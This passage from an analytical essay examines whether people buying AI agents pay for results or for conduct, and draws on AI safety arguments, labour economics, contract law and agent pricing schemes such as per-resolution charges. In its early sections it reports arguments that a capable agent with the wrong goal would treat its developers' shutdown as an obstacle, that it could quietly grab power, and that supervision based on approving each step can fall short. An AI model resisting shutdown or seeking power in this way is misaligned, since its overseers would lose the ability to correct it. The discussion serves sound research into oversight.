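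Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that much thinking pursues outcomes even when it doesn't appear to. In a 2021 conversation, Ngo asked him to consider an agent that turns down money because of a concept such as honour. Yudkowsky replied that either an observer can understand honour as helping to "navigate a path through time to a destination", or optimising for other final outcomes wouldn't have produced it. A merchant's honour would fit the first description if it brought customers back. Ngo objected that people often don't see their concepts this way, even though evolution produced those concepts, and gave the instinct not to kill as an example. Yudkowsky answered that people lack insight into this part of their own minds. He thinks the underlying pattern is simple, and that simple patterns carry over to situations only weakly similar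 to the ones where they arose.

He also suggested taking an agent whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility theory and working out how to pump money out of it. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, for example, will pay a penny for each swap until it runs out of money. But an agent that turns down money for the sake of honour needn't have circular preferences, since it can consistently rank honest poverty above dishonest wealth. Grietzer, in The Gradient, accepts that expected utility theory can describe his virtuous agents too, though with an unnatural-looking utility function.

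Yudkowsky's dilemma about honour is a serious problem for a developer who trains an agent only on profit, because the agent would stay honourable only while honour was profitable. It is much less serious for a developer who rewards honourable conduct directly, since honour then doesn't have to emerge from training for something else. So the dilemma is most serious if developers must reward results, and critics can't use it to prove that they must.

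Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, starts from the difficulty of the task instead. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start to say so of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares argues that a long task, such as a large and novel engineering project, keeps producing surprises, so an agent that reliably finishes it must keep returning to its target after each one. This is what he means by wanting. He adds, with less argument by his own account, that the target needn't be the one the agent's developers trained it on, just as evolution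 selected people for passing on their genes and they still invented birth control. If an agent like this has the wrong target, its developers' attempt to shut it down is another obstacle to reaching that target.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in a review of Soares's post, connects this to commercial demand. He argues that investors see it as a defect to fix when a model doesn't try hard to accomplish long-term goals by itself, even though people who worry about AI find this a relief. Byrnes doesn't think this settles the matter, because an AI could want to finish a project and want even more strongly to act with integrity, as some people do.

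Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Ought credits with many of its ideas, argues in the discussion under the post that Soares overstates the connection. He thinks a system may be good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X. A user can test this by asking it about Y instead. If it switches readily, the user controls what it pursues, whereas the usual arguments about AI risk assume that people can't control or test what an AI wants. Soares's defenders reply that the world is too complicated for a complete plan. A chess program can't list all its moves before the game starts, so it has to keep planning as the game unfolds. Another commenter answers that the user can ask again at each point. On a six-month project, a person could review each hour of the AI's work and rate how good it looked for the long-term objective. The AI might then want good ratings, or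 something else entirely, rather than the six-month result. The commenter thinks it's unclear how much less capable this would make the AI.

Byrnes thinks the sacrifice could be enormous. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), he examines a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The AI thinks in an environment where it can't affect the outside world, then proposes a step such as sending an email. A person sometimes audits the proposal before anyone carries it out, and scores how wise it looks. Training on that score, a form of foresight approval, adjusts only the thinking behind that one step and never uses what happened next. Byrnes agrees that this would avoid the danger of rewarding an AI for grabbing a little power unnoticed and doing better at its task as a result. But the AI would still plan ahead and predict consequences,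 because the auditor's opinion depends on them, and he expects it would come to care about some of them.

His stronger complaint is that foresight approval limits what the AI can do. Suppose the AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its bolts. This may be an excellent idea, but the auditor hasn't followed the project closely enough to know. To teach the AI to make useful proposals, the auditor would have to pick this one out of perhaps a million that look much the same, and might have to redo much of the project to do so. The auditor also can't tell whether the AI is really unsure about a laser safety rule when it asks for $225 to buy the official standard. Foresight approval also discourages good moves that people can't understand. Expert Go players said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing like the program AlphaGo.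 Byrnes calls the loss of ability "potentially infinite", since such an AI might never achieve anything significant.

That would mean ambitious projects must be judged by their outcomes. But Byrnes assumes that future AI will learn by reinforcement, roughly as a human brain does, and warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. For the AI of 2023, he thought that avoiding outcome judging might be no disadvantage, or even an advantage.

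His argument also concerns an agent with no stake in the project beyond the next audit. He says even a lazy employee isn't like this, because an employee cares at least a little about what happens after sending an email. A good engineer wants the plane to fly, even if her employer judges only how well she works. An agent that shared this aim might propose the useful question about bolts even if no auditor could recognise it as useful. But its developer would have to instil the aim using scores that don't depend on whether the plane flies, and an agent that wants the plane to fly already has some of the wanting that worries Soares.

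## How is skilled human work judged and paid?

An aircraft maker pays most of its engineers a salary that doesn't depend on how well the plane flies. If buyers who want results had to pay by results, such arrangements would be rare, at least for valuable work. Buyers wanted results from engineers, doctors and lawyers long before AI agents existed, so how buyers pay for skilled human work is a fair test of the critics' claim.

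### How common is pay tied to results?

Labour economists use the term "performance pay" for bonuses, commissions and piece rates. A commission depends on an outcome, whether a customer bought, and a piece rate depends on products, the items a worker made. Neither rewards how well somebody worked, so the name is confusing. A bonus can reward almost anything, including a manager's opinion of how carefully someone worked.

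*Performance Pay and Wage Inequality* (Lemieux, MacLeod and Parent, 2009) studied 3,053 male heads of household in private US jobs between 1976 and 1998. The share of jobs with performance pay rose from about 38% in the late 1970s to around 45% in the 1990s. These figures are high partly because the economists counted any job in which they observed the worker receiving at least one such payment over the years. In the late 1970s, only about 12% of the men received a performance payment in a given year. The median payment was a modest 4.4% of earnings, or $2,200 for someone earning $50,000.

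Pierce and Gittleman found in *How prevalent is performance-related pay in the United States?* that jobs with performance-related pay accounted for nearly two-fifths of the hours Americans worked in 2013, and that this share was falling. More recent figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What types of nonproduction bonuses are available to workers?*, cover only bonuses that aren't tied by a formula to the individual's own productivity. In March 2026, 51% of private-industry workers had access to such a bonus. These bonuses include profit-sharing, but also holiday bonuses and payments for recruiting a colleague, and they made up 2.9% of total compensation.

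Pay by results is most common where results are easy to count. In Lemieux and colleagues' data, 78% of sales workers were in performance-pay jobs, against 30% of craftsmen. It can also go with high pay. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A look at incentive-based versus time-based pay in 2016* (2017), sales workers with incentive pay averaged $35.31 an hour and those without it $15.82. That gap doesn't show that commissions make people sell more, because the jobs differ and people who expect to sell a lot have good reason to choose a job that pays commission. An employer who can't see an applicant's ability may offer commission to attract such people, so outcome-based pay can help select workers as well as motivate them.

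Critics could fairly answer that employers use their judgments of workers to decide promotions and dismissals as well as salaries. Lemieux and colleagues regard even a small bonus as a sign that the employer evaluates the worker carefully, and they expect the evaluation to affect promotions and basic pay too. In its published account of its culture, Netflix promises a severance package to people who keep producing mediocre work, however hard they try. A manager at the company Wave suspects, in the essay *Process Orientation*, that even Netflix uses vaguer methods to assess individuals, because nobody can cleanly separate one programmer's results from a team's.

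The critics also expect buyers to switch to paying for results as measuring them gets cheaper, but the historical evidence is mixed. Piece rates were more common around 1900 than they are today, and employers moved towards promotions and long careers as clerical and managerial work grew. Performance pay then spread during the 1980s, and Lemieux and colleagues consider cheaper information technology as one explanation. But Pierce and Gittleman found that its share was falling by 2013, after decades of further progress in computing, and none of the causes they examined explained much of the fall. They also found a long-term shift in performance-related pay from low-wage to high-wage jobs, which somewhat supports the critics. Even so, the general claim that people buy valuable work mainly by paying for its results fits these figures badly.

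### Why a fixed wage can be the better bargain

One explanation for fixed wages is risk. Tying pay to output encourages effort, but it also makes workers' income depend on luck, so workers who dislike risk will want higher pay in return. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) thought this didn't fully explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks and employers can measure only some of them.

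Suppose a worker has ten hours to split between a task the employer can measure, such as answering letters, and one it can't, such as understanding the customers. The value of the work is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each task, so neither task is useful without the other. An even split is worth √(5 × 5) = 5. If the employer pays a bonus for letters alone, a worker who cares only about money spends all ten hours on them, and the work is worth √(10 × 0) = 0. A fixed wage does better if the worker will put in the hours without a bonus and split them as asked.

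A lazy worker on a fixed wage who works only two hours, split evenly, still produces work worth 1, which is better than none. But a bonus may do less damage than the example suggests. If it raised the total to 14 hours and the worker still gave three of them to the customers, the work would be worth √(11 × 3), or about 5.7. The employer would then gain if the bonus cost less than the extra 0.7.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best rate of bonus when a job has one measured task and one unmeasured task:

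α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The C terms describe how the worker's cost of effort rises, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. The denominator lowers the bonus further if the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measure is noisy (σ²).

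With a perfect measure, the formula's denominator is 1. Suppose an extra hour is worth $50 on the measured task and $80 on an unmeasured task. If each extra measured hour displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, the best bonus is 50 − 80 × 0.5 = $10 an hour. It would be $50 if the tasks didn't compete. If each extra measured hour displaces a full hour, the best bonus is −$30, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful.

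The paper's best-known result, that the ideal contract can be a fixed wage, needs stronger assumptions. The worker must be willing to do a certain amount of work without any incentive, and must not care how it is divided among tasks. Time spent on one task must come entirely from the others. Pay must rise in a straight line with the measure, and the job must be worth nothing if the worker neglects the unmeasured part. Under these assumptions, a fixed wage is best even for a worker who is indifferent to risk. A bonus does harm by drawing the worker's attention away from the unmeasured part, even if luck plays no part in the work.

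Real contracts often match the model's predictions. Homeowners rarely include a bonus for finishing on time in a remodelling contract, even though delays can be miserable. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that such a bonus would make the builder less careful and less helpful. Commercial buyers, who can specify and check quality more easily, often do include one. Fast-food chains typically give the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit incentive based on profit or sales. A franchisee running a nearly identical restaurant keeps at least 90% of sales after royalties, but also owns the long-term value of the business, and so has a reason not to damage it for short-term gain. Other explanations are possible. For example, homeowners change their minds about the design halfway through, which would make a deadline hard to enforce.

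Schools have had the same trouble with test scores. Opponents of paying teachers by their pupils' results argued that teachers would drop curiosity and clear writing to teach whatever the tests covered. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils the test answers to improve her own rating, which researchers would call reward hacking if an AI system did it.

A developer can't train an agent with the equivalent of a fixed salary, though. An employer can pay a fixed wage because the worker arrives with a conscience, some interest in the work and years of education. In the training formula described earlier, a score that never varies always equals its own average, so R − b is zero and the model doesn't change. The agent still has to learn to care about the unmeasured task, and that requires a score, whether for outcomes or for something else. The multitask model gives developers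 a good reason not to train only on the easily measured part of a job, but it doesn't show how to score the rest.

### When to check results and when to check conduct

Employers who don't pay by results still have to make sure that the work gets done. The management scholar William Ouchi asked why a parts distributor needed so many more people in its warehouses than in its purchasing department. The purchasing department had 22 employees, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouses, which only stored and shipped the items, needed about 1,400 employees, including 150 managers. The purchasers could let manufacturers compete on price, so they didn't have to study how the parts were made. The warehouse foremen couldn't rely on price competition and had to watch people work.

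*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) argued from cases like this that the right kind of supervision depends on how easily managers can measure results and how well they understand the method that produces them.

| | Managers understand the method | Managers don't understand the method |
|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Check results or conduct (Apollo moon programme) | Check results (fashion boutique) |
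| Results are hard to measure | Check conduct (tin-can plant) | Rely on selection, training and shared norms (research laboratory) |

Nobody can write down the rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique's owner can judge each buyer by sales, profit margins and unsold stock. In a tin-can plant, anyone who sees the machines and workers doing the right things in the right order knows that the cans are being made properly, without inspecting them. Cans are easy to count, though, so the plant is an odd example of work whose results are hard to measure. NASA could have judged the Apollo programme by its steps or by its result, since the engineers had specified every step and everyone would know whether the capsule came back. It had hundreds of controllers monitor the steps because learning of a mistake from a failed mission was unacceptable.

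Apollo is the most useful of these cases for the argument about AI. A capsule's return is a very clear result, and NASA cared about it enormously, but the agency still managed the work by controlling how people did it.

Neither judging results nor setting rules works well at a research laboratory. Ouchi points out that the value of a discovery may take ten, twenty or even fifty years to become clear, and no set of rules produces breakthroughs. The laboratory therefore hires a few people whose long schooling has taught them to value good science, and it supports the seminars, conferences and publications that reinforce those values. Hospitals similarly rely on medical training that tests recruits' integrity as well as their skill, because an auditor usually can't work out how much each nurse or doctor contributed to a patient's recovery.

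This is close to a practice in MacIntyre's sense, and it shows that an organisation can rely on a practice even when it can't measure results or conduct precisely. Ouchi says that shared norms work badly when staff turnover is high or people come from very different backgrounds. He also warns that an organisation relying on them can go far wrong before anyone corrects it, because its evaluations are slow and subtle. He illustrates his framework with examples but doesn't test whether organisations that follow it do better. He treats a tin can and a boutique's profit alike as "output", although a change in fashion can wipe out the profit without affecting the can.

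### What the law requires of skilled workers

English construction law gives courts two standards for deciding who pays when skilled work goes wrong. A contractor who designs and builds something may have a duty to use reasonable skill and care in the design, or a duty to produce a design that is fit for its purpose, according to a commentary published by Mondaq. The duty of care applies to how the contractor does the work, while fitness for purpose applies to what the contractor hands over, so careful work is no defence under the second standard if the result is inadequate.

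The difference between them was worth €26.25 million in the UK Supreme Court's *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017). The energy company E.ON had hired Højgaard to design and install the foundations for two offshore wind farms in the Solway Firth, between England and Scotland. E.ON required bidders to follow J101, an international design standard. One value in J101's formulae turned out to be wrong by a factor of about ten, so engineers who used it greatly overestimated the strength of the foundations. The foundations began to fail soon after the project finished.

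Højgaard had followed the recognised standard and, as the law firm RPC notes, had used reasonable skill and care, but it still lost. Under the technical requirements, the design also had to ensure a lifetime of twenty years, and all five judges held Højgaard to that. They reasoned that a contractor who promises to meet a criterion generally takes the risk that the customer's own specification makes it impossible to meet. E.ON had described its requirements, including J101, as a minimum, and Højgaard was responsible for identifying where the design needed to exceed that minimum.

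The twenty-year promise could have meant two things. One reading judges the outcome: the builder guaranteed that the foundations would last twenty years, so a freak storm in year twelve could put a builder who had done nothing wrong in breach. The other judges the product, because the builder promised only a design that could reasonably be expected to last that long, and no later storm could change whether the design met that standard. The court didn't have to choose between these readings because the foundations failed on both.

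French law makes a similar distinction between an obligation of means and an obligation of result. Under an obligation of means, the client has to prove that the professional was at fault, while under an obligation of result, the client only has to show that the result wasn't achieved, and the other party is liable unless it proves that an outside event, such as a natural disaster, prevented it. In the Mercier case of 1936, France's highest civil court held that a doctor promises conscientious and attentive care in line with current science, not a cure. A firm that carries goods has to deliver them. One job can include both kinds of duty. Under a 2002 statute, French hospitals are generally liable for treatment only if they were at fault, but they must compensate patients for infections caught in hospital unless they can prove an outside cause.

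Company directors get even more protection. Under the business judgment rule in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, courts presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision served the company. As long as that presumption stands, the court won't consider whether the decision turned out badly. The main reasons judges give are that courts are poor at working out afterwards how risky a decision looked when it was made, and that directors who had to pay for every loss would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take.

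The rule can also count against directors whose decision looks profitable. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the board of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company for $55 a share, about 48% above the market price. The directors approved the deal in a meeting of around two hours, relying mainly on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive, and the Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent for not informing themselves first. The standard remained, but Delaware soon removed most of its financial consequences by letting companies shield directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness.

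These rules roughly follow the ancient distinction between carpentry and medicine. Courts tend to require a result where the worker largely controls it, as a haulier does, and care where good work can fail because of the patient's body or the market. But Højgaard lost because of the terms it had agreed to, and the parties could have agreed to different ones. Customers sometimes pay for the result itself, partly because it's easy to measure, but they may also want someone else to carry the risk. A contractor who accepts that risk will try to charge for it, much as an insurer would, and the buyer can decide whether the guarantee is worth the price.

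### Can judges ignore luck?

A standard of care is useful only if the people applying it can ignore the result. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested whether people can do this in five studies published in 1988, in which students judged decisions about medical treatment or gambles for money. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that caused chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. Judged only by expected years of life, this was a sound choice, since a 92% chance of 15 more years averages 13.8, against 10 without surgery.

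Some students read that the operation succeeded and others that the man died. The students rated the same decision as better when he lived. In other versions of the task, a good result made them think the decision-maker was more competent, or made them more willing to let that person decide for them. Outside a laboratory, it might be sensible to judge a decision by its result, because a death can be a clue that the doctor overlooked something. Baron and Hershey ruled out that explanation by making clear to the students that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings.

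Company boards are no better at ignoring luck, or perhaps don't try. In their 2001 study *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan estimated how much of the change in companies' profits came from things no chief executive could have caused, such as movements in the world oil price for oil companies. They then checked whether pay followed that part, and found that chief executives' pay rose about as much for a lucky dollar of profit as for any other dollar. Companies with a large shareholder on the board paid less for luck, by roughly a quarter to a third for each such shareholder, which suggests that close supervision helps. A board might have a good reason to pay more in an oil boom if rival firms are bidding for its chief executive, but that wouldn't easily explain why better-supervised boards do it less.

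Some managers try to keep results out of their judgments. *Process Orientation* describes a manager at Wave who reviews as many of an employee's decisions as possible and asks whether each was right given what the person knew at the time. The essay quotes a colleague's advice to "judge the shot while the ball is in the air". Wave also gives its managers a written description of how an ideal person in each role would act, such as "resourcefully debugs complicated issues", and they compare the employee's behaviour with it. The company still uses results when it revises what it expects of everyone, as the hospital did when it changed its procedure. The essay describes one manager's method and gives no figures on whether it works.

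The best experimental comparison supports judging people by outcomes. Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov, Shefali Patil, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Some had to answer for how they reasoned, some for how accurate they were and some for both, while a control group answered for neither. All the accountable groups forecast better than the control group. Those judged on accuracy did better than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over the ten months.

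Earlier researchers had mostly warned that holding people accountable for outcomes worsens their judgment. Forecasting tournaments may avoid this problem because of how they are scored. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that really is 80% likely has an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming certainty would raise the average to 0.20, so forecasters do worse by exaggerating. Luck matters much less over many questions than on a single one, and forecasters can learn from each result. A surgeon's or a director's rare, large decisions offer neither advantage.

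The people judged on their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge, and observers who drew on that knowledge became more accurate themselves. Judging people on both reasoning and accuracy produced better forecasts than judging reasoning alone, and better sharing than judging accuracy alone. These results support the critics if an employer wants a single forecaster to be right, but an employer who wants a whole department to improve has a reason to pay for good explanations too.

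### Ritual and protection for insiders

A worker judged by conduct can learn to perform the conduct and forget its purpose. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan she thinks is useless because it will look better in the record. One reader of *Process Orientation* described managers who care about setting up a procedure and checking that people follow it, but not about whether it achieves anything or can even be followed. The essay had tried to guard against this by insisting that a process is good only if it produces good outcomes. But somebody has to check whether it does, and the people who wrote the procedure have little reason to do so.

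The wind farms show how expensive this can be. If Højgaard had owed E.ON only ordinary care, it could have defended itself by citing J101, and E.ON would have had to pay for the repairs. Every other contractor using J101 would then have had the same defense and less reason to look for the mistake. Liability for the result gave at least one party a strong financial reason to find out whether the profession's standard was right.

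Standards of conduct can also protect the people who set them. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), an English court held that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. If a patient complained about a common but poor treatment, the views of other doctors who used it therefore counted against the complaint. Forty years later, in *Bolitho*, the House of Lords limited this protection by allowing judges to reject a professional opinion that doesn't withstand logical analysis.

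American courts had faced the problem earlier, in the case of two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Working radio receivers would have picked up warnings of the weather, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time, so the owners had done nothing wrong by the custom of the trade. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held them liable. He wrote that a whole trade may be slow to adopt new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. Radios were cheap and their benefit was plain before the storm, so he could fault the whole industry's standard without blaming the owners simply because the barges sank.

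## What do buyers of AI agents pay for?

Companies sell AI agents in four main ways: by subscription, by use, by completed task or by result. The critics claim that wanting results leads buyers to pay for them. If so, payment by result should be common, at least where sellers can measure results cheaply. Salesforce, a large seller of business software, uses several of these methods. Its *Agentforce Pricing* lists agents at $125 a month per employee, about 10 cents per action, $2 per conversation or $2 per customer problem resolved.

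### How common is payment by result?

For its *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), the investment firm ICONIQ surveyed more than 300 executives at software companies that build AI products. Subscriptions were still the most common way of charging, used by 57% of companies according to the trade publication SaaStr. Some 42% of companies charged for usage, and 23% charged for outcomes, up from 18% six months earlier. The shares overlap because companies combined 1.7 methods on average, so a company that charges for outcomes may still earn most of its money from subscriptions.

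The consultancy Bain separates outcomes from output, which is close to the distinction between outcomes and products. It looked at AI companies, and at software companies adding a charge for AI to their per-user prices. About 35% charged for effort, in units such as credits or tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), about 55% for output, and only about 10% for outcomes. Some sellers that told ICONIQ they charge for outcomes may be charging for what Bain would call output.

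Buyers are more willing to pay for results than their contracts suggest. *CX buyers want outcome-based pricing, yet their contracts still pay for effort*, an HFS Research survey of companies that outsource customer service, found that 76% were open to paying by outcome or by a share of the gains, but only 5% had such a contract. These figures cover customer service in general, including work that people do. Of the 304 very large companies that HFS Research (2026) asked about AI-led services, 72% were comfortable with outcome-based pricing, yet 73% frequently used contracts that pay for time and materials.

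Other surveys give higher figures that are harder to interpret. Forrester's *Which Technology Service Providers Are Strategic To The Enterprise?* reports that more than half of 2,078 decision-makers use outcome-based pricing, but that figure covers technology services of all kinds. Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* says that 18.7% of 830 software buyers use it. Elsewhere, Futurum Group describes the same survey as asking what buyers prefer, so the 18.7% may not reflect actual contracts.

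HFS says buyers' contracts differ from the pricing they want because of measurement, since outcome-based pricing works only when both sides trust how the outcome is measured. This supports the critics, who expect such pricing to spread as measurement improves. They can also point out that a buyer with a monthly subscription can cancel if the agent is useless.

### What counts as a resolved problem?

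Payment by result is most developed in customer service, where sellers charge for each "resolution". They define a resolution by what happens in the conversation, because they usually can't see whether the customer's problem has gone away. Most people would take the word to mean that it has.

Fin, an agent from the company formerly called Intercom, costs $0.99 per resolution. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, describes two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "that helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help. The company cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, and it doesn't charge if Fin's last message was a clarifying question the customer ignored. But it charges when a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration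 and passes the conversation to a person.

Fin's owner can charge even after a customer asks for a person. If the buyer has set Fin to collect information before the handover, and the customer gives up during that step, the conversation counts as resolved. This is hard to reconcile with Sher's statement elsewhere on the page that a request for a person means no charge.

Salesforce announced that buyers of its Help Agent would pay nothing if a customer "walks away unhappy". Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, got more exact conditions for a charge from Prasad Raje, a senior product executive at the company. The conversation must have at least two turns, and the customer's last feedback must not be explicitly negative. In addition, either the conversation ends without a handover to a person or the feedback is explicitly positive. In practice, a buyer avoids paying for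 an unhappy customer only if that customer says they are unhappy or asks for a person. If the customer instead goes silent for two hours in a chat, or ten minutes on a call, the buyer pays $2. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next".

Under rules it introduced in May 2026, Zendesk waits until a conversation has gone 72 hours without a follow-up, then has a language model read it and decide whether the agent resolved the request. Zendesk charges only for the resolutions the model confirms, which it calls "verified". The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* put Zendesk's price in April 2026, before these rules, at about $1.50 for buyers who commit to a volume and $2 for the rest. Zendesk is moving existing customers over gradually and refers questions about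 the new prices to its sales team.

The Pricing Conundrum imagines a furniture retailer whose customer gives up on the agent and buys from a competitor. To fill in the details, say the customer wants a replacement for a broken table leg. After a couple of messages, the agent politely directs the customer to a claims form that no longer exists. The customer looks for it, gets annoyed and never writes back.

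| Seller | Price per resolution | Does the retailer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Yes, unless Fin detects frustration and hands over to a person |
| Salesforce | $2 | Yes, after two hours of silence in a chat |
| Zendesk | About $1.50 to $2 before May 2026 | Yes, if a language model reading the chat thinks the agent resolved the request |

Zendesk's check would catch an agent that plainly failed to answer, but it would probably miss this failure, because the model reads only the conversation, which contains a clear and relevant answer. Zendesk (2026) says that customers pay only for problems that are "genuinely, confirmably resolved", but the model can't confirm from a transcript that the form exists.

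A seller could charge only when customers confirm that they are satisfied. Among trade writers, Mitchell (2026), in *Outcome-Based Pricing Models*, says that Salesforce already does this, and Activant's *The Digital Payroll* (2026) says the same of Fin, but Raje's and Sher's accounts contradict them. Requiring confirmation would create a different error, since many satisfied customers also close the window without responding. It would also give the seller a reason to pester customers for confirmation.

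By the luck test, these charges are partly based on outcomes. Two customers might get the same useless answer about the table leg. One has a free evening and writes back to complain, while the other has a train to catch and forgets about it. Fin's owner charges for the second conversation but not the first, although the agent did equally bad work in both. The charge depends on whether the customer writes back, but the retailer cares about whether the table gets its leg. The retailer's bill therefore varies with luck, as it would if the retailer paid for outcomes, even though it is paying only for a proxy.

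This error may cost the retailer little. If an agent handles 1,000 conversations, solves 600 problems, loses 100 customers who give up silently and passes 300 to a person, the retailer pays Fin's price 700 times. That is $693, or about $1.16 for each problem solved, which may still be a bargain. The effect on the seller's incentives is more worrying. The seller earns as much from a customer who gives up as from one it helps, and it loses 99 cents whenever a customer who would have given up asks for a person instead. Its main reason to do better is that the retailer might notice and leave. Info-Tech, a research firm, advises buyers to track repeat contacts and later work to correct mistakes themselves. Mitchell says many contact centres treat a case as resolved only if the customer doesn't call back within 30 days.

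### Shares of savings and revenue

Some sellers charge for effects further from the conversation. In an earlier survey, ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI* (2026) found that companies experimenting with outcome-based pricing most often tied it to cost savings (36%) or revenue (18%). Activant, another investment firm, cites HighRadius, a finance-software company that charges a fraction of what its client saves, and Dex, which charges a success fee of 20% to 30%, like an executive recruiter.

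A buyer who pays a fee based on savings is judging the work fully by its outcome. But the fee can rise even if the agent works no better, as when an agent chases unpaid invoices and an economic upturn makes everyone pay sooner. Measuring the effect may also take a while, so a company that charges for each disputed card payment it wins back might wait weeks to learn whether it has earned anything. Activant reports that Parloa, which sells customer-service agents, objects that sellers build a permanent premium into these contracts to cover uncertainty about who caused the result.

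OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models power many of these agents, sell mainly by subscription and by the token. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, predicted that licensing, intellectual-property agreements and outcome-based pricing would give sellers a share of the value AI creates in fields such as drug discovery. Her forecast is weaker evidence of what buyers pay for than a signed contract would be.

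This matters for the critics' argument because the company that sells resolutions is often not the one that trains the model. A seller may earn $2 per resolution but pay the model's developer for tokens whether or not the customer was happy. The developer still wants to keep the seller's business, but its income doesn't rise and fall with each resolution. Fin is an exception, because the same company collects the fee and trains the model, which links payment to training much more directly. According to Salesforce (2026), which completed its purchase of Fin in September 2026, the agent runs on Fin's own models, trained for customer service.

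### Paying for conduct

Intercom also charges for Fin following instructions. A buyer can write a procedure that ends with Fin passing the conversation to a person, and pays $0.99 when Fin carries it out. A bank might want Fin to identify the customer, ask three questions about a suspicious payment and then call in a fraud specialist. The bank pays even if the specialist never recovers the money, so it is paying for Fin's conduct, although Intercom calls this an outcome. One reason Intercom gave for switching from charging for "resolutions" to charging for "outcomes" was that buyers could then design workflows that meet compliance requirements and include a person where necessary.

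For sales work, Fin's owner charges $9.99 when the agent decides that a potential customer meets the buyer's criteria and $0.99 when it decides that one doesn't, whether or not the customer later buys anything. The tenfold difference gives the owner a reason to prefer an agent that applies the criteria leniently. But the buyer wrote the criteria, so it can read the conversation and check whether the agent applied them properly.

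Buyers also have legal reasons to care about conduct. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. If the airline had been paying per resolution, it would probably have paid for that conversation as a success, because the passenger got a clear answer and acted on it.

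Some buyers' contracts set rules for how a model must behave. A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to require that the language models they buy answer truthfully and stay ideologically neutral. If an agency ends a contract because the seller hasn't complied, the seller must pay the cost of taking the model out of service. People disagree about what counts as neutral, but the requirement applies to how the model answers, regardless of how useful the agency finds the model.

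Evidence about private buyers is thinner and comes largely from sellers and advisers. Mansfield, who advises companies negotiating with Salesforce, recommends that the order form define a resolution, specify how the parties will settle disputes and require reports that let the buyer verify the bill. Salesforce offers transcripts if a buyer disputes a charge. Zendesk records why it put each conversation in a particular price tier, and says its agents for employees give staff only information they have permission to see. Sellers presumably build such features because buyers ask for them, though that doesn't show how many buyers would refuse to buy without them. Close supervision is common. Almost half of the companies in ICONIQ's larger survey said a person has to step in on at least 30% of their agents' tasks.

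Contracts could also make somebody liable for bad work. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, propose that employees who supervise AI receive a share of the value of successful work and pay a fine for approving defective work. The fine multiplied by the chance of an audit should equal the damage, so if a defect costs $1,000 and auditors check one job in ten, the fine would be $10,000. This gives a supervisor who isn't averse to risk the right incentive to check. Few employees could pay such a fine, but the paper's proof assumes that the company can collect it.

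Xu and colleagues also simulated two styles of supervision on software repairs, using language models as the supervisors. In one style the supervisors kept asking for more work, and in the other they aimed for a correct result at low cost. The economical style used an average of 9,400 tokens instead of 21,100, with almost the same overall success rate (48.2% against 48.8%). But on the hardest repairs, success fell from 39.8% to 25% because the supervisors stopped too soon. The researchers told the models how to behave, so the experiment doesn't show that payment would produce either style. They call the economical style "outcome-max", but it is product-judged, because its outcome is whether the finished repair passes its tests.

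### Tests of paid work

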